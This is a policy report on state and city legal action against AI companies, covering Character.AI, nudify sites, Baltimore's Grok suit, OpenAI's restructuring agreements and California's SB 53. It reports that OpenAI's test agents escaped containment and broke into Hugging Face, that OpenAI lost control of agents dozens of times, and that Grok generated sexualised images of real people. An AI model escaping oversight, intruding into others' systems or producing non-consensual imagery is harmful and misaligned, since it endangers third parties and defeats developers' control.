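If the court counts conversations instead of children, the same 20,000 children at fifty conversations each would produce a million violations and a maximum penalty of $10 billion, or two and a half years of the company's revenue at the 2024 rate. A judge would be unlikely to award anything close to that, but other states are suing under their own statutes. The company could pay an award nearer $200 million without changing ChatGPT, so an order on age checks or parental controls would probably matter more to users.

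### Character.AI's limits and its bankruptcy

Several states began investigating Character.AI well before Kentucky sued the company. Their investigations followed a 2024 wrongful-death suit in which a family alleged that the company's chatbots had formed an exploitative relationship with a child and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. The states found potential violations of consumer-protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

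These investigations may have influenced the company's October 2025 ban on open-ended chats for minors. They were probably under way by then, in which case executives knew that several states might sue. The company was also under other pressure, so the states deserve only part of any credit.

The investigations don't appear to have produced a signed agreement before Character.AI went bankrupt. On 14 October 2026, the day eight states sued OpenAI, forty attorneys general, including Kentucky's, warned the bankruptcy court that Character.AI's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that users could get around them. A future buyer could also reverse them.

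A buyer might have a strong motive to do so, because teenagers' attention is part of what made the service valuable and the buyer will want to recover the purchase price. The buyer could also acquire users' private conversations about their mental health and relationships, including conversations with characters posing as therapists.

Bankruptcy makes Kentucky's suit less useful too. A bankruptcy normally freezes lawsuits against a company, but federal law exempts suits by governments enforcing rules of this kind. Kentucky can therefore still seek an injunction, but it would have to collect any penalty through the bankruptcy, where little money may be left. An injunction against the old company also may not bind a new owner.

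The attorneys general reserved the right to oppose a sale or a bankruptcy plan, but their notice does not by itself bind a buyer. To make the protections last, the attorneys general would need the judge to require any buyer to keep the ban on open-ended chats for minors, maintain working age checks and accept limits on its use of old conversations.

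## What can a city do about an AI company's product?

A city can sue an AI company over its product if the city has a suitable law and available lawyers, but few cities have both. San Francisco has used a state statute to shut down, at least in California, eleven websites that undress people in photos. Baltimore sued xAI over Grok under a local ordinance, but the case had led to no known change to Grok by early December 2026. New York City wrote its own rule for hiring algorithms but barely enforced it.

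### Where a city gets its power

Cities have only the powers that their states give them. Many states let cities govern their local affairs under a charter, an arrangement called home rule, while others authorise cities' powers one at a time. Even a home-rule city can't sue over a misleading product unless it has its own consumer-protection ordinance or permission to sue under the state's statute.

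California's Unfair Competition Law allows the city attorneys of Los Angeles, San Diego, San José and San Francisco to sue on their own, but not most other city attorneys in the state.

Baltimore relies on an ordinance it passed in 2023. The city had already used it against the betting companies DraftKings and FanDuel and the lending app Dave, according to Technical.ly. Ben Yelin of the University of Maryland told the site that cities often do better with state consumer law than with local statutes alone. He also said almost all local AI laws cover governments' own use of AI.

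Suing in the state's name also has a procedural advantage, because an out-of-state company can more easily move a city's own case to federal court. Federal courts can hear disputes between citizens of different states, and a city usually counts as a citizen for this purpose, while a state does not.

A city also needs staff to bring a case. Most city attorneys' offices spend their time defending the city against lawsuits, checking contracts and drafting ordinances. San Francisco has a team that brings cases, and the caption of *People of the State of California vs. Sol Ecom, Inc* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2024) lists the team's chief, assistant chief and three deputies. Baltimore's complaint against xAI lists three city lawyers and six from a private firm, DiCello Levitt. Hiring a firm lets a smaller office take on a case of this size, though firms prefer cases that might pay.

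### San Francisco's suit against "nudify" sites

A "nudify" site uses AI to turn an ordinary photo of a clothed person into a realistic nude. Two of San Francisco's senior litigators, both mothers of teenage girls, read an article about such images and texted it to the city attorney, David Chiu, asking to investigate. On 15 August 2024 Chiu sued the owners of 16 of the most-visited sites (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2024). He alleged that they had broken state and federal laws on deepfake pornography, intimate images and child pornography, and therefore also the Unfair Competition Law.

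These sites were easier targets than a general-purpose chatbot because their owners could hardly claim that customers were misusing the product. The sites charged for undressing people in images and did little else, and one advertised its nudes as a quicker alternative to taking a woman on dates.

The owners were hard to find, however. Chiu's original complaint named some defendants only as "Does", and it took his office until March 2025 to identify several of them and add more sites. Many of the owners were outside the United States. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the case would be difficult but that the city might win by default if owners ignored the suit. The city could then seek orders affecting the companies that register web addresses, host sites and process payments. Such orders could shut a site down even if its owner never appeared in court.

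The first judgment came on 30 May 2025. Briver LLC, which had allegedly run two of the sites, agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent injunction against operating any site that makes non-consensual deepfake pornography. By 2 June, ten of the most-visited sites were offline or blocked in California, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025).

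The office credited some domain registrars, which sell web addresses, and registries, which run endings such as ".com", with helping to take sites down. They cooperated willingly. A registrar has little reason to defend the operator of such a site once a city attorney calls. Much of the suit's early success therefore came from informal pressure on businesses the city had not sued.

Progress then slowed. *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) includes an update from Chiu in February 2026. Eleven of the original sites were down, only one more than in June 2025. The city had served eight defendants with the lawsuit, two of whom, Briver and Richard Tang, had settled. It expected default judgments against at least three companies and was still trying to serve a man named Gaofan Xu.

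Tang, who developed an app called Deepnude, was the most combative defendant. Particle.news' *San Francisco Wins Settlement in AI Deepfake Porn Lawsuit* reported that, before settling, he argued that the tool was protected speech and that Section 230 shielded him. The Section 230 argument looks weak, because the law covers content that someone else supplies and his tool made the nude image itself. Because he settled, the case may never produce a ruling on either defence.

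Nobody appears to have published a check on whether the eleven sites came back under other names, and an operator can buy a new web address in minutes. A site that only blocks Californians is still available to everyone else, and to Californians who disguise their location. San Francisco says people built these tools by training open-source image models on pornography, and the suit can't remove copies of those models by closing websites. Briver's injunction is more durable because it covers any future site the company runs.

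In July 2026 Chiu turned to larger companies. He sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters over thirteen apps, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). Most of the apps were advertised as face-swapping tools. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) reported that he gave the companies 28 days to remove the apps and cut ties with the developers, and that he based his case on the stores' payment systems. Apple and Google are much better targets for pressure because they have American offices and reputations to protect, they can remove an app in a day, and anyone with a phone can check whether it has gone.

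Criminal prosecutors can act faster by seizing websites. In September 2026 Alvin Bragg, Manhattan's district attorney, announced that his office had seized twelve celebrity deepfake sites, which showed the likenesses of 1,200 people (Cole, 2026, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*). Bragg took down more sites at once than San Francisco had in eighteen months. Seizure suits a site devoted to illegal images, but it would make little sense for a chatbot that millions of people use for ordinary purposes, where the aim is to change one feature.

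### Baltimore's suit against xAI

Baltimore sued xAI, X and SpaceX on 24 March 2026, becoming the first American city to sue over Grok's sexualised images. Virginia brought similar claims under state law eight months later.

Baltimore's ordinance borrows the definitions in Maryland's consumer-protection statute. A statement can break the law if it has the capacity to mislead consumers, even if the city can't identify anyone who was misled. In *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), the city argues that the companies behind Grok and X presented them as safe, rule-governed products. X's rules promised "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, and its chief executive at the time told the Senate in 2024 that the policy could cover computer-generated images. xAI's policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people. Yet Grok was making such images, so the city says the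 companies were breaking their own rules.

This is a clever use of rules that companies write mainly to restrain users. xAI can answer that banning conduct doesn't guarantee that nobody will get around the ban. That answer is weaker when the company claims "zero tolerance", and weaker still when its own software produces the banned image and posts it.

Some of the supporting evidence is poor:

- The city says the companies "admitted" to lapses in their safeguards on 2 January. The admission was a post by Grok's account, and a chatbot's reply to a user is not obviously a statement by its developer.
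- It attributes to xAI a web page promising that Grok's "spicy" mode could not produce deepfakes of real people. The page is not on xAI's main website, so the city may have to prove who wrote it.
- It links a surge in images to Elon Musk's post of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Grok made about 300,000 images in the nine days before the post and nearly 600,000 a day afterwards. But X had launched its photo-editing feature two days before Musk's post, which may explain much of the rise.
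- It estimates that 175,000 to 180,000 residents had X accounts, by applying the national rate of use to the city's population. Its own inputs give about 173,000.

The last error is small, but the number of people affected could matter when a judge counts violations.

The unfairness claim avoids most of these problems because it doesn't depend on what X promised. The city says consumers can't reasonably protect themselves, since Grok can make an image of someone who has never used it and doesn't know it exists.

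Baltimore asks for civil penalties, an end to the "exploitation of Baltimore's residents" and reforms to the platform's design and marketing, but its formal request names no filter or setting. The city gives more detail in the complaint's list of violations, where it faults the companies for lacking effective age restrictions, failing to disclose the risks of uploading a photo, and leaving out safeguards that are standard in the industry. A judge would need to turn these into specific instructions, such as blocking sexualised edits of any uploaded photo of a real person.

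Such an order would be difficult to confine to Baltimore. If xAI blocked the edits only for users in the city, someone in Ohio could still edit a photo to undress a Baltimore resident. Protecting residents therefore requires blocking the edits everywhere. That would also protect people elsewhere, but it gives xAI grounds to object that one city is setting national policy.

The companies had not responded publicly when StateScoop covered the filing in *Baltimore sues X, claiming Grok lacks ‘meaningful guardrails’ for explicit deepfakes*. By 28 May they had moved the case to federal court, according to *Baltimore City's Suit Against Musk Heads To Federal Court* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). There appears to have been no ruling on the claims since then, and xAI's defences are not publicly known in detail. The complaint seems written to head off a Section 230 defence, since it describes Grok as the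 "creator of these images" and says it does more than pass on what users supply.

xAI's tactics in the private suit in San José are some guide. There it asked the judge to pause the case and move it to Texas, citing terms of service that three of the plaintiffs had allegedly accepted by clicking "Got it", KQED reported. The judge refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The Texas argument should be weaker still against Baltimore, which is suing to enforce its ordinance and not as a user of X.

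### New York City's rule for hiring algorithms

New York City wrote a law specifically for software that scores or ranks job applicants, instead of asking a court to apply an old consumer law to AI. The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it.

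The auditor's main task is to compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. For each group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although the employer may face a claim under ordinary discrimination law. The city hoped that disclosure would embarrass employers into buying fairer tools, and that vendors would improve their tools to keep customers. Developers have no duty under the law unless they use the tool to hire.

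For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or is used to overrule a human's conclusion. Each employer decides whether its own tool fits that description. The researchers used the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or uses no such tool.

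The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations. New York's state comptroller, who audits local agencies, reported in December 2025 that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. Rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them, and the city's helpline misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

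The penalties are small too, at no more than $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, though each day of use can count as a separate violation. Larger fines would not have helped much while the city was finding almost no violations. The city would do better to require every large employer to declare whether it uses a scoring tool, including employers that think their tool falls outside the law. Inspectors could then check a sample of the answers without waiting for an applicant to guess that a tool had been used.

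### Power over data centres

Local governments have much stronger powers over the buildings where AI models run than over the products themselves. Almost any town can use zoning to refuse a data centre or limit its size, without a consumer statute or litigation team. In November 2026 voters in several states used local ballot measures to restrict data centres, largely out of concern about electricity bills, water and pollution.

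A town's vote to reject a data centre can delay a developer's expansion or raise its costs, but it doesn't change how a model behaves. Residents still get the same chatbot as everyone else, running on computers in another place. A data centre may also serve many companies, and its owner may have no say over their models.

No locality appears to have made permission for a data centre depend on how the models inside it behave. Such a condition would be hard to defend, because land-use rules generally have to address the effects of the building itself, such as noise or traffic. Few planning departments could test a model, either. A town might have more success offering a tax break in return for the company's promise to publish reports of serious safety incidents, for example. But its residents would probably prefer cheaper electricity to such a promise, and a town that asks for too much may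 lose the project to a neighbouring town.

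## How did two attorneys general gain a say in OpenAI's safety oversight?

OpenAI began as a charity, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so it needed them not to object when it restructured in 2025. In return, it promised to leave the charity in control of the business and to keep a board committee that can stop the release of a model. Neither state appears to have gone to court over these promises. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, both states sent subpoenas, and California sued under consumer-protection and nuisance law, which it could have done without any agreement.

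### Why OpenAI needed the states' consent

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most work, benefits all of humanity. Such a charity has too many beneficiaries for them to oversee its managers themselves, so state law gives that job to the attorney general. Delaware's attorney general represents OpenAI's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, wherever they are incorporated, and these include OpenAI, which has its headquarters in San Francisco.

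Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told LAist that the nonprofit form made it hard for OpenAI to raise capital and pay staff in shares. OpenAI therefore wanted a more conventional for-profit company. If either state had objected, the plan could have gone before a judge, leaving investors unsure what they owned. Fortune (2025) called Delaware's decision not to object a "critical regulatory hurdle".

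Consumer law rarely gives a state this much leverage. An attorney general enforcing consumer law has to find a violation, and the company can wait to see whether a lawsuit comes. In this case, waiting hurt OpenAI, and the two states could also ask for things that no consumer statute requires, such as a safety director's right to attend board meetings. Alabama lacked this leverage because OpenAI is neither incorporated nor headquartered there. It issued a subpoena over the Hugging Face break-in (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but OpenAI needed nothing from the state.

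### A year of negotiation

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. She hired outside lawyers and Moelis, an investment bank. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, ran his own investigation and coordinated with her.

In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) dismissed the petition as resting on "serious misconceptions". But that May OpenAI replaced its first restructuring plan with one in which the nonprofit would control a new public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must normally balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The Delaware Department of Justice credits the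 change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The department has an interest in saying so, and Elon Musk was also suing to stop the restructuring. Still, its claim is plausible because OpenAI could hardly close the deal over the states' objections.

In September Bonta and Jennings met OpenAI's lawyers in Wilmington and then wrote to its board. *Too Much Chatter?* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025) reports that their letter said the restructuring "is subject to review" and cited news reports linking chatbot conversations to suicides. "The recent deaths are unacceptable," they wrote, as quoted in WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. They added that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it. They could therefore hold OpenAI to its own stated purpose without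 first arguing that it had deceived anyone.

Later that month Bonta said he was encouraged by OpenAI's response and noted that the restructuring gave the company a reason beyond user safety to change ChatGPT, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Besides the private lawsuit over a teenager's death, the need for Bonta's approval therefore gave OpenAI a reason to hurry with its parental controls and age-prediction software.

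### What OpenAI promised

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Department of Justice, 2025) on 27 October. Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day, subject to similar conditions.

The most important safety term concerns the Safety and Security Committee, a group of the nonprofit's directors who oversee how OpenAI develops and deploys models. The committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives its directors' papers. The nonprofit and the company also had to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety.

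Much of this was already in place. The nonprofit's board had set out the committee's authority in September 2024, and the memorandum describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice". The states mainly made it harder for OpenAI to take that power away as the business moved into a new company.

When the PBC's directors decide a safety or security question, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If delaying a model would cost a billion dollars, for example, they must not treat that loss as a reason to release it. They could still justify the release by arguing that a delay would let a less careful rival get ahead, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether that was their real reason.

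The other terms in California's memorandum give the state information and warning more than control.

| Subject | What OpenAI promised California | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meetings | Senior company staff available every quarter, and nonprofit directors twice a year, with timely information about operations | A duty to report safety incidents |
| Major changes | 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new company mission, a material cut in its own rights or a headquarters outside California | A power to block the change without going to court |
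| Safety committee | Advance notice of material changes to its authority | A minimum notice period |
| Outside experts | The nonprofit pays the reasonable costs of the state's review of those major changes | Money for reviewing models |
| Teenagers | OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks | Any particular measure, deadline or test |

The last row shows how little the attorneys general gained from their September letter. They had told OpenAI that users' deaths were unacceptable, but then accepted one sentence that OpenAI could satisfy by carrying on as before.

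### Who can enforce the promises

California's memorandum binds OpenAI until both sides agree in writing to end it, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no penalties, and because it is not a consent judgment, Bonta would have to sue to enforce it.

The PBC builds the models, but the named party to the agreement is the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, so the state's clearest route is to make the foundation use its control over the company. The company's certificate of incorporation also includes the directors' duty on safety, which makes that duty more permanent than a promise in a letter. In Delaware, Jennings can act for the beneficiaries if the foundation's directors neglect the mission. The memorandum gives members of the public no right to enforce it.

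Neither attorney general can halt a model under these terms. The committee can, but it doesn't have to, so it could approve every release without breaking the agreement. The foundation could also give up the special shares that give it control, though California should get notice first.

### Did the states concede too much?

Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had urged them to reject the plan, arguing that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit business since at least November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and he returned within days. After the deal, the group's co-president, Robert Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business.

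Critics also thought the charity was giving up too much value. Weissman had earlier estimated the premium for control of OpenAI at $30 billion or more, The Markup (2025) reported. Under the final deal, the foundation got about 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*.

The overlap between the two boards is the most serious weakness. A year after the deal, the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* found that nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board. As foundation directors, they are supposed to restrain a company they also help run. OpenAI had promised to add a second director who, like Kolter, served only on the foundation's board, and in September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. His appointment met Delaware's condition about seven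 weeks before the deadline. California's condition, however, requires a "current" director to serve only on the foundation's board. If "current" meant someone already serving in October 2025, one of the overlapping directors should have left the company's board.

*OpenAI Report Card* is less reliable on the committee's resources. It says the memorandum requires the foundation to staff the committee properly, but the memorandum has no such clause. The foundation has a right to use the company's staff, research and models free of charge when it reasonably needs them for the mission, and the foundation's board decides if the two disagree. The committee could use that right to get its own engineers.

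Supporters of the agreement can note that the first plan was much worse. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the restructuring, counted twenty concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) and called the outcome a "substantial improvement", though still contrary to the charity's mission. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware praised the agreement for keeping a nonprofit in control while leaving OpenAI free to compete (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025).

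These were probably the strongest safety commitments any government had then negotiated with a single frontier developer. The main companies' 2023 promises to the White House were voluntary, and the joint letters from dozens of attorneys general had produced no signed terms. The European Union had imposed broader duties, but by statute rather than negotiation. Still, the two states could have asked for more, such as a duty to report serious incidents to both offices. OpenAI badly wanted their consent, and this duty would have been a small burden.

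### Musk's lawsuit and the planned share sale

Musk had made Bonta a party to his suit, and in early 2025 Bonta asked the court to dismiss him from it, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). When the states accepted the restructuring, Musk's lawyer said they could not "sanitize" unlawful conduct through a hasty deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Before the trial, OpenAI asked both offices to investigate Musk. OpenAI won the case, though an appeal was expected, according to BitcoinWorld's *State attorneys general launch investigation into OpenAI, subpoena issued by New York*.

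The trial mattered to the states mainly for its evidence. OpenAI had promised California "robust" policies on conflicts of interest. Documents from the case showed that Altman held more than $2 billion in stakes in companies that did business with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, his fellow director Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held shares.

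In May 2026 a coalition of more than fifty organisations asked Bonta to revisit the deal in light of the trial, as Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) announced. He had kept some room to do so by making his consent conditional on OpenAI having given him accurate information and withheld no material facts. But he would have to show that the new evidence proved a breach of that condition, and a judge might hesitate to unwind a company that investors had already put money into. He does not appear to have reopened the deal.

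When OpenAI filed confidentially for a share sale in June, the two states did not get a comparable second chance. The memorandum does not require 21 days' notice for an ordinary share sale, as long as the foundation keeps control. New shareholders would add to the pressure for profit, but the company's directors would still have to ignore that pressure on safety questions. Ten other attorneys general asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's business dealings before the sale.

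### After the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in was the first serious public test of the arrangement. The agents involved were running on experimental models during OpenAI's own testing, so halting a release would have come too late to prevent it. The committee also oversees development and could have required better containment, but it is not publicly known whether it did.

Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The subpoena sought details about model security and its risks, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware had served its own subpoena by early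 November.

On 16 November, California sued the foundation and the company. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

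If that is right, a year of access to OpenAI's executives had not given the state the facts it needed. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start" (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The agreement may have helped with that early contact, but meetings are a poor substitute for a duty to hand over incident records.

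The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public-nuisance statute, not charity law. That was a sensible choice, because the Unfair Competition Law carries penalties and the memorandum has none. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI told Boone that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

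### Could states do the same to other developers?

Attorneys general mostly lack similar leverage over the other leading American developers, because those companies did not begin as charities. Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of its board, much as the OpenAI Foundation has power over its company. But Anthropic never had to move a charity's business into a new company. In June 2026 it was also preparing a share sale, Fortune (2026) reported, but it needed no equivalent of the consent that OpenAI sought from Bonta and Jennings.

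A company does not come under an attorney general's supervision just by being a public benefit corporation (PBC). In Delaware, shareholders with a large enough stake can sue if a PBC's directors fail to balance profit against the public purpose. Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company are ordinary corporations, and xAI gave up its PBC status before it became part of SpaceX. State officials who want similar promises from these companies need another source of bargaining power, such as a lawsuit the company wants to settle or a statute that applies to all of them.

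## What hold do state AI laws give officials over frontier developers?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied to all the largest developers since 1 January 2026. It requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state does not appear to have fined anyone under the law by early December, although a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking it several times. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the state office that receives incident reports said the law did not require a report.

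### What a statute adds

An attorney general who dislikes a developer's safety practices can already use consumer-protection law, but has to show that the practices are deceptive or unfair. It is hard to accuse a company of deception about its testing if it has said nothing about it. SB 53 removes the option of saying nothing, because it requires large developers to explain publicly how they handle the worst risks.

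Suppose a company's framework says that outside experts will test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, and the company skips the test to meet a launch date. Skipping the test would itself violate SB 53, even if no customer had read the framework and nobody was harmed. Under consumer law, by contrast, the state would have to argue that the promise mattered to people buying a chatbot subscription.

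The company still decides what to promise. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill prescribes no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A developer may also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger points.

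A company is legally safer deleting a strict promise than keeping and breaking it, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague wording. But the company must make the deletion public.

### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), as enacted, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only large developers have to publish a framework, and only they risk fines. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a very capable model under much lighter duties. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk and that it may need to pass another law.

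The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Wrong ballot deadlines, sexualised images and replies to suicidal teenagers fall outside that definition. Critics quoted by CalMatters (2025) also wanted the law to cover disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage.

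| What a large developer must produce | When | Who can read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Reviewed at least once a year | Everyone |
| Transparency report on each new frontier model, with a summary of its risk assessments | By the time of release | Everyone |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) |
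| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Cal OES |

If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The public can't get incident reports through a records request. From 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the company has no right to avoid one by fixing the problem first. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI was earning that much from ChatGPT about every two hours at the end of 2024. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the late changes. Those changes also barred local governments from regulating frontier models, so San Francisco can't write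 a stricter rule on catastrophic risk.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, which is probably its biggest weakness. The advocacy group expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

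SB 53's protection against retaliation covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Those employees can sue if they are punished for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel for reports. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility, and legislators removed contractors altogether. An engineer on another team who sees a worrying log would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations of a statute. That law now covers reports that a company ignored its own framework, because SB 53 makes doing so a violation.

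### Complaints that OpenAI broke its own framework

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made the first known complaint in February 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, called for special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model in that risk category, without these safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said the safeguards applied only if the model could also work alone for long periods.

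Ambiguity in its framework gives a company only a partial defence. SB 53 excuses a false statement about compliance if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. A judge would have to decide what the framework meant, and there is a good argument for reading unclear passages against the company because it wrote the document by itself.

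The group's second complaint, in September, is stronger because anyone can check it. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, which said it would assess each new model and assign it a tier from one to three for each of four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had since made three major releases (the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra) without publishing tiers for any of them.

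OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had put Astra in the framework's highest category for cyber risk. But the Midas Project points out that the framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face break-in had made widely known.

OpenAI might also say that it assigned the tiers privately. That would answer the charge of ignoring its framework, but probably not the whole complaint, since SB 53 requires the report on each new model to summarise the assessments made under the framework. Bonta's office could check whether OpenAI had assigned the tiers with one investigative demand for them. If a court counted one violation per release, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. If it counted each missing tier separately, the maximum would be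 $12 million, only about a day's revenue for OpenAI at the 2024 rate.

There is no public sign that Bonta has acted on either complaint. The California Department of Justice said in September that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state laws, but it didn't mention a case under SB 53. The caption of his November suit over the Hugging Face attack doesn't cite SB 53 either. Yet the department alleges in that suit that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to the conduct SB 53 was written to punish.

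The available remedies may explain why the caption omits SB 53. That law's enforcement section provides for a fine and doesn't mention injunctions, whereas the two laws the caption cites, on unfair competition and public nuisance, allow a judge to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models. Such an order would be worth far more to the state than a $1 million fine. Bonta could still use a breach of SB 53 to support his Unfair Competition Law claim.

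### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI sent a report anyway. KQED reported that a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

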